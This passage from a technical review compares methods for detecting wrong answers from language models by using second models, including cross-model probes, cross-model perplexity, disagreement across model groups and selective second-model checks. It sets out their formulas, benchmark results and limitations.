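Semantic entropy's below-chance score follows almost directly from the choice of errors. The test included only errors that did not vary across repeated samples, while some of the correct answers varied, so the correct answers looked more uncertain. The drops for token probability and P(True) are more informative because neither score depends on repeated samples.

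In the cross-model probe, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe predicts from the second model's activations whether the answer is wrong. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two probes' scores and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on validation data.

Tan and colleagues chose this design because different models seldom repeated the same error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama is five times as large, so it may have known many of the answers. But a Llama with only 3 billion parameters also helped, raising the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.825 to 0.845. The 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. Second models from the Qwen family raised it slightly less,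 to 0.836 with 3 billion parameters and 0.869 with 72 billion.

### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Probes require labelled examples and access to activations. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid both requirements. A second model reads the first model's answer without writing anything, and a program records the probabilities that the second model gives to the tokens. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, they define two scores:

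cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

cross-model entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the second model's probability, t runs from 1 to T, and w runs over all possible tokens. Cross-model perplexity is high when the answer is improbable under the second model. If the second model gives the tokens of a two-token answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. Cross-model entropy measures the second model's uncertainty about the next token at each position, regardless of which token the first model wrote there.

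For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy doesn't depend on the answer, because the second model's distribution over the first token depends only on the question. On multiple-choice questions, it therefore measures the second model's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between the models. Cross-model perplexity on these questions is 1 divided by the second model's probability for the letter the first model chose.

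Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. In each pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA with and without a passage to consult, and GSM8K. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own token entropy.

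The table compares more methods, using only pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over 5 percentage points.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's token entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| First model's semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
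| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| P(True) from the second model | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Cross-model perplexity beat the first model's own entropy on MMLU and GSM8K but not on TriviaQA. Without the passage, semantic entropy was the best method, and it needed no second model.

Checking whether the second model gave the same answer as the first beat both new scores on all four tasks. Gorbett and Jana point out that writing an answer takes more compute than reading one. This is a strong argument for the new scores on GSM8K, where solutions could run to 256 tokens. It is weaker on TriviaQA, where answers had at most eight tokens, and it hardly applies to MMLU, where the second model has to write only one letter.

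Asking the second model directly whether the answer was right did little better than chance on most tasks. The GSM8K figure for this method is uncertain because the study reports an average of 0.463 for eight of the pairs, but its individual results for the same pairs average 0.625.

### A different model or just a better one

The second model was at least as accurate as the first in all of these tests, so the results may reflect its accuracy rather than its independence. A second model that was always right would disagree with every wrong answer and no right ones, so its disagreement would have an AUROC of 1 no matter how similar the two models' training was.

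Gorbett and Jana's results for individual pairs on GSM8K fit this explanation. Grouping them by the second model's accuracy gives these averages for the method that checks whether the answers match:

| Second model | Its accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24% | 0.74 |
| Llama-1B | 37% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61% | 0.86 |
| OLMo-7B | 84% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 0.96 |

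Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU the second model doesn't need to be more capable, because the AUROC of cross-model perplexity didn't correlate with the accuracy gap between the models. But the gap is a poor measure of the second model's skill, since it is also large when the first model is very weak. The second model's own accuracy matters a great deal. The AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 in the 11 MMLU pairs where the second model got at least 62% right, but only from 0.56 to 0.58 in the four pairs where it got 56% or less.

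Pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy are a better test of whether independence alone is enough. The two models' accuracies differed by 5 points or less in five cases across the four tasks. In all five, cross-model perplexity detected errors less well than the first model's own entropy.

The worst result came from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with the passage, where they got 64% and 65% right. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.421, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the models had the same gaps in knowledge. Shared gaps could make the score no better than chance, but they don't easily explain why it was worse. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers had an even lower AUROC of 0.301, so the wording or length of its answers may have distorted both scores.

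When a clearly better model is available, using its answer is often better than using it to detect a weaker model's errors. Switching to the better model's answer whenever the two differ gives the same results as always using the better model. On GSM8K, comparing answers with Qwen2.5-7B detected Qwen2.5-0.5B's errors with an AUROC of 0.970, but this has little practical value because the larger model solved 90% of the problems and the smaller one 24%.

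Cross-model perplexity makes more sense when a small model handles most requests and a larger one takes over only when the perplexity is high. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap between the models this recovers, averaged over every possible share of requests sent to the larger model. Cross-model perplexity scored 0.80 on MMLU and 0.63 on GSM8K. They describe 0 as the score for random choice, but their formula gives random choice a score of 0.5, so the GSM8K result is only modestly better than random.

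Error detection is also useful when a company can't replace the model it is checking, or when that model is already the best available. In the second case, the checking model has to contribute something other than greater skill.

There is good evidence that a second model can improve error detection. In Xue and colleagues' tests, adding a weaker model helped even for Llama-3-70B. *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides a more direct test, using questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers written by all six, without being told which model had written each one. Every judge's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own, after adjustment for how lenient the judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

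### Comparing repeated answers across several models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, check a model against a group of models of similar size. They represent each answer by an embedding of its meaning and define three quantities:

own variation = 1 − average similarity among the checked model's answers

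total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the checked model's answers and the group's answers

disagreement = total uncertainty − own variation

Suppose the group consists of the checked model and four others, and answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The checked model and one other always answer "Sydney", and the other three always answer "Canberra". The checked model's own variation is 0, but its total uncertainty is 3/5.

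Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty as the sum of the checked model's own variation and its disagreement with the group. The model's own variation cancels out in this sum, leaving the average difference between its answers and the group's. Its variation affects the total separately only if the model belongs to the group.

Ten answers can come from one model or from five models giving two each, so the method can be compared with self-consistency at the same number of samples. Across five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the group's answers raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 0.14 on questions within a conversation, and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. With newer commercial models, the AUROC on short factual questions rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and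 from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues also varied the number of answers. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Answers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5 from the checked model | 0.74 |
| 10 from the checked model | 0.75 |
| 20 from the checked model | 0.77 |
| 1 from each of five models | 0.89 |
| 2 from each of five models | 0.87 |

One answer from each of five models was thus much more informative than 20 answers from one model, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In the study's main results for TriviaQA, ten answers from one model gave an AUROC of 0.77 and two from each of five models gave 0.82, a gain of 0.04 instead of 0.12. The study doesn't explain the difference. Its main tests also used only 100 questions per task.

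A higher AUROC made little difference to accuracy when the system could abstain. When it answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest scores, using the group's answers raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points and lowered it on two of the ten tasks. The system could also use the same answers in a panel vote to choose a better output, as in Liu's experiments, and this might help more than abstaining.

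Disagreement from weaker models can make a good model's answers look doubtful. Using the group lowered the AUROC in eight of the 50 combinations of model and task, and five of these involved Llama-3.1-8B. On GSM8K, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models, its AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626. However, on TriviaQA the group improved error detection even for Qwen2.5-32B, which is much larger than the models it was checked against.

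The method works best when each question has one right answer that different models express similarly. Gains were smallest on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and QASPER (questions about scientific papers). GSM8K problems have one right answer, but two correct solutions can use different wording and steps. Comparing only the final numbers would avoid this problem, which may be why that approach worked so well in Gorbett and Jana's tests.

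Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than more complicated ways of choosing the group. Groups made of copies of one model with random noise added to their weights generally gave smaller gains.

Five models take longer to load than one, even when the total number of answers is the same. On a single graphics card, the TriviaQA test took 392 seconds with five models and 244 seconds with one. With five cards running in parallel, the five models took about 78 seconds.

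### Calling a second model only when needed

Xue and colleagues reduce the cost by calling a second model on only some questions. Their rule uses the average difference in meaning among ten answers from the first model:

- If the difference is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
- If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer.
- If it is between the two, sample ten answers from a second model, and flag the first model's answer if the two sets differ too much.

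Relative to the cost of self-consistency, the extra computation is roughly

p × N₂/N₁

where p is the share of questions that go to the second model, and N₁ and N₂ are the two models' numbers of parameters. If a 70-billion-parameter model checks half of the answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, the extra cost is about 2.7 times the cost of self-consistency alone.

They tested all 20 ordered pairs of five open models on three sets of factual questions. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest average gain in AUROC was between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on the question set. The savings were modest, since keeping 95% of this gain took 72% to 87% of the second-model calls, and keeping 70% of it took 40% to 49%. When the second model was weaker than the first, calling it on only some questions worked better than calling it on all of them.

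Self-consistency received less computation in this comparison, but more samples probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work in which the benefit of additional samples levelled off after three to five, and the TriviaQA results from Hamidieh and colleagues show little improvement from 5 to 20 samples.

The rule can miss the errors for which a second model is most useful. In the Chris Rea example, Llama's answers differed by only 0.18 on average. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the system would accept "Elkie Brooks" without calling Mixtral. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models separated right from wrong answers best when the checked model's own answers varied least. They criticise methods that call a second model only in doubtful cases.

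Setting the lower threshold close to zero would reconcile the two approaches. Xue and colleagues choose the thresholds using 400 labelled questions, and their rule allows a value that low. The system would then check consistent answers too, and save calls by flagging the most inconsistent ones immediately. This setting would suit someone mainly concerned about confident errors.

### Access, cost and missed errors

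None of these studies compared every method on the same answers, so the table below isn't a ranking.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Hesitant guesses | Confident errors |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call | Errors the model recognises on rereading | Errors it accepts again |
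| Self-consistency or semantic entropy | Text only | Several more answers and a way to group them | Guesses that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
| Probes on two models | Activations and labelled examples | Second model reads the answer | Many repeated errors | Some repeated errors, especially on new kinds of question |
| Cross-model perplexity | Second model's probabilities for a given text | Second model reads the answer | Confident errors the second model doesn't share | Shared errors |
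| Matching final answers | Text only | One answer from a second model | Errors the second model doesn't repeat | Identical shared errors |
| Similarity to a group's answers | Text only | None beyond self-consistency if the number of answers is equal, except for loading models | Repeated errors that most of the group doesn't share | Errors that most of the group shares |
| Second model in doubtful cases | Text, plus labelled examples for setting thresholds | Ten second-model answers on some questions | Errors with some variation between samples | Repeated errors below the lower threshold |

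Cross-model perplexity can also raise a false alarm when a correct answer has unusual wording.

### Newer models, documents and code

Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters answering short questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested self-consistency on stronger models, using 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from the GPT-4.1 family for a university course. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples for 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with slightly higher overall accuracy, was this consistent less often, and 36% of its consistent answers were wrong.

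A smaller test of Claude models on 48 GPQA questions had a similar result. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus was more consistent than Sonnet but slightly less accurate.

The other single-model baselines were not clearly better. In Ding's test on 50 questions, self-consistency had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but these differences were well within the margin of error.

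Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same answer text on only 56% of questions. Shuffling the options between samples could therefore reveal some guesses that only appear consistent, without a second model.

A model from another company would miss some of the remaining errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14. That rate is much higher than Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, partly because theirs also counts questions that the second model got right. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

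*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the same model with reviews by a different one, using code and longer documents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Which model did better also depended on the material. With the same instructions, Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% vs. 29.8%) but a lower one on tutorials (24.5% vs. 40.7%).

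Using a different model can also add false alarms. Among 1,995 false alarms from GPT and Gemini reviewers, Song identified 136 in which the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the text didn't exist.

Song's scoring of the reviews may have favoured the mixed pair. A program matched each finding to the planted errors, partly by comparing the finding's wording with descriptions in Korean, and nobody checked the matches by hand. In the first round, which supplied the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while most of GPT-5.4's were in Korean. The program may therefore have missed errors that Claude had found.
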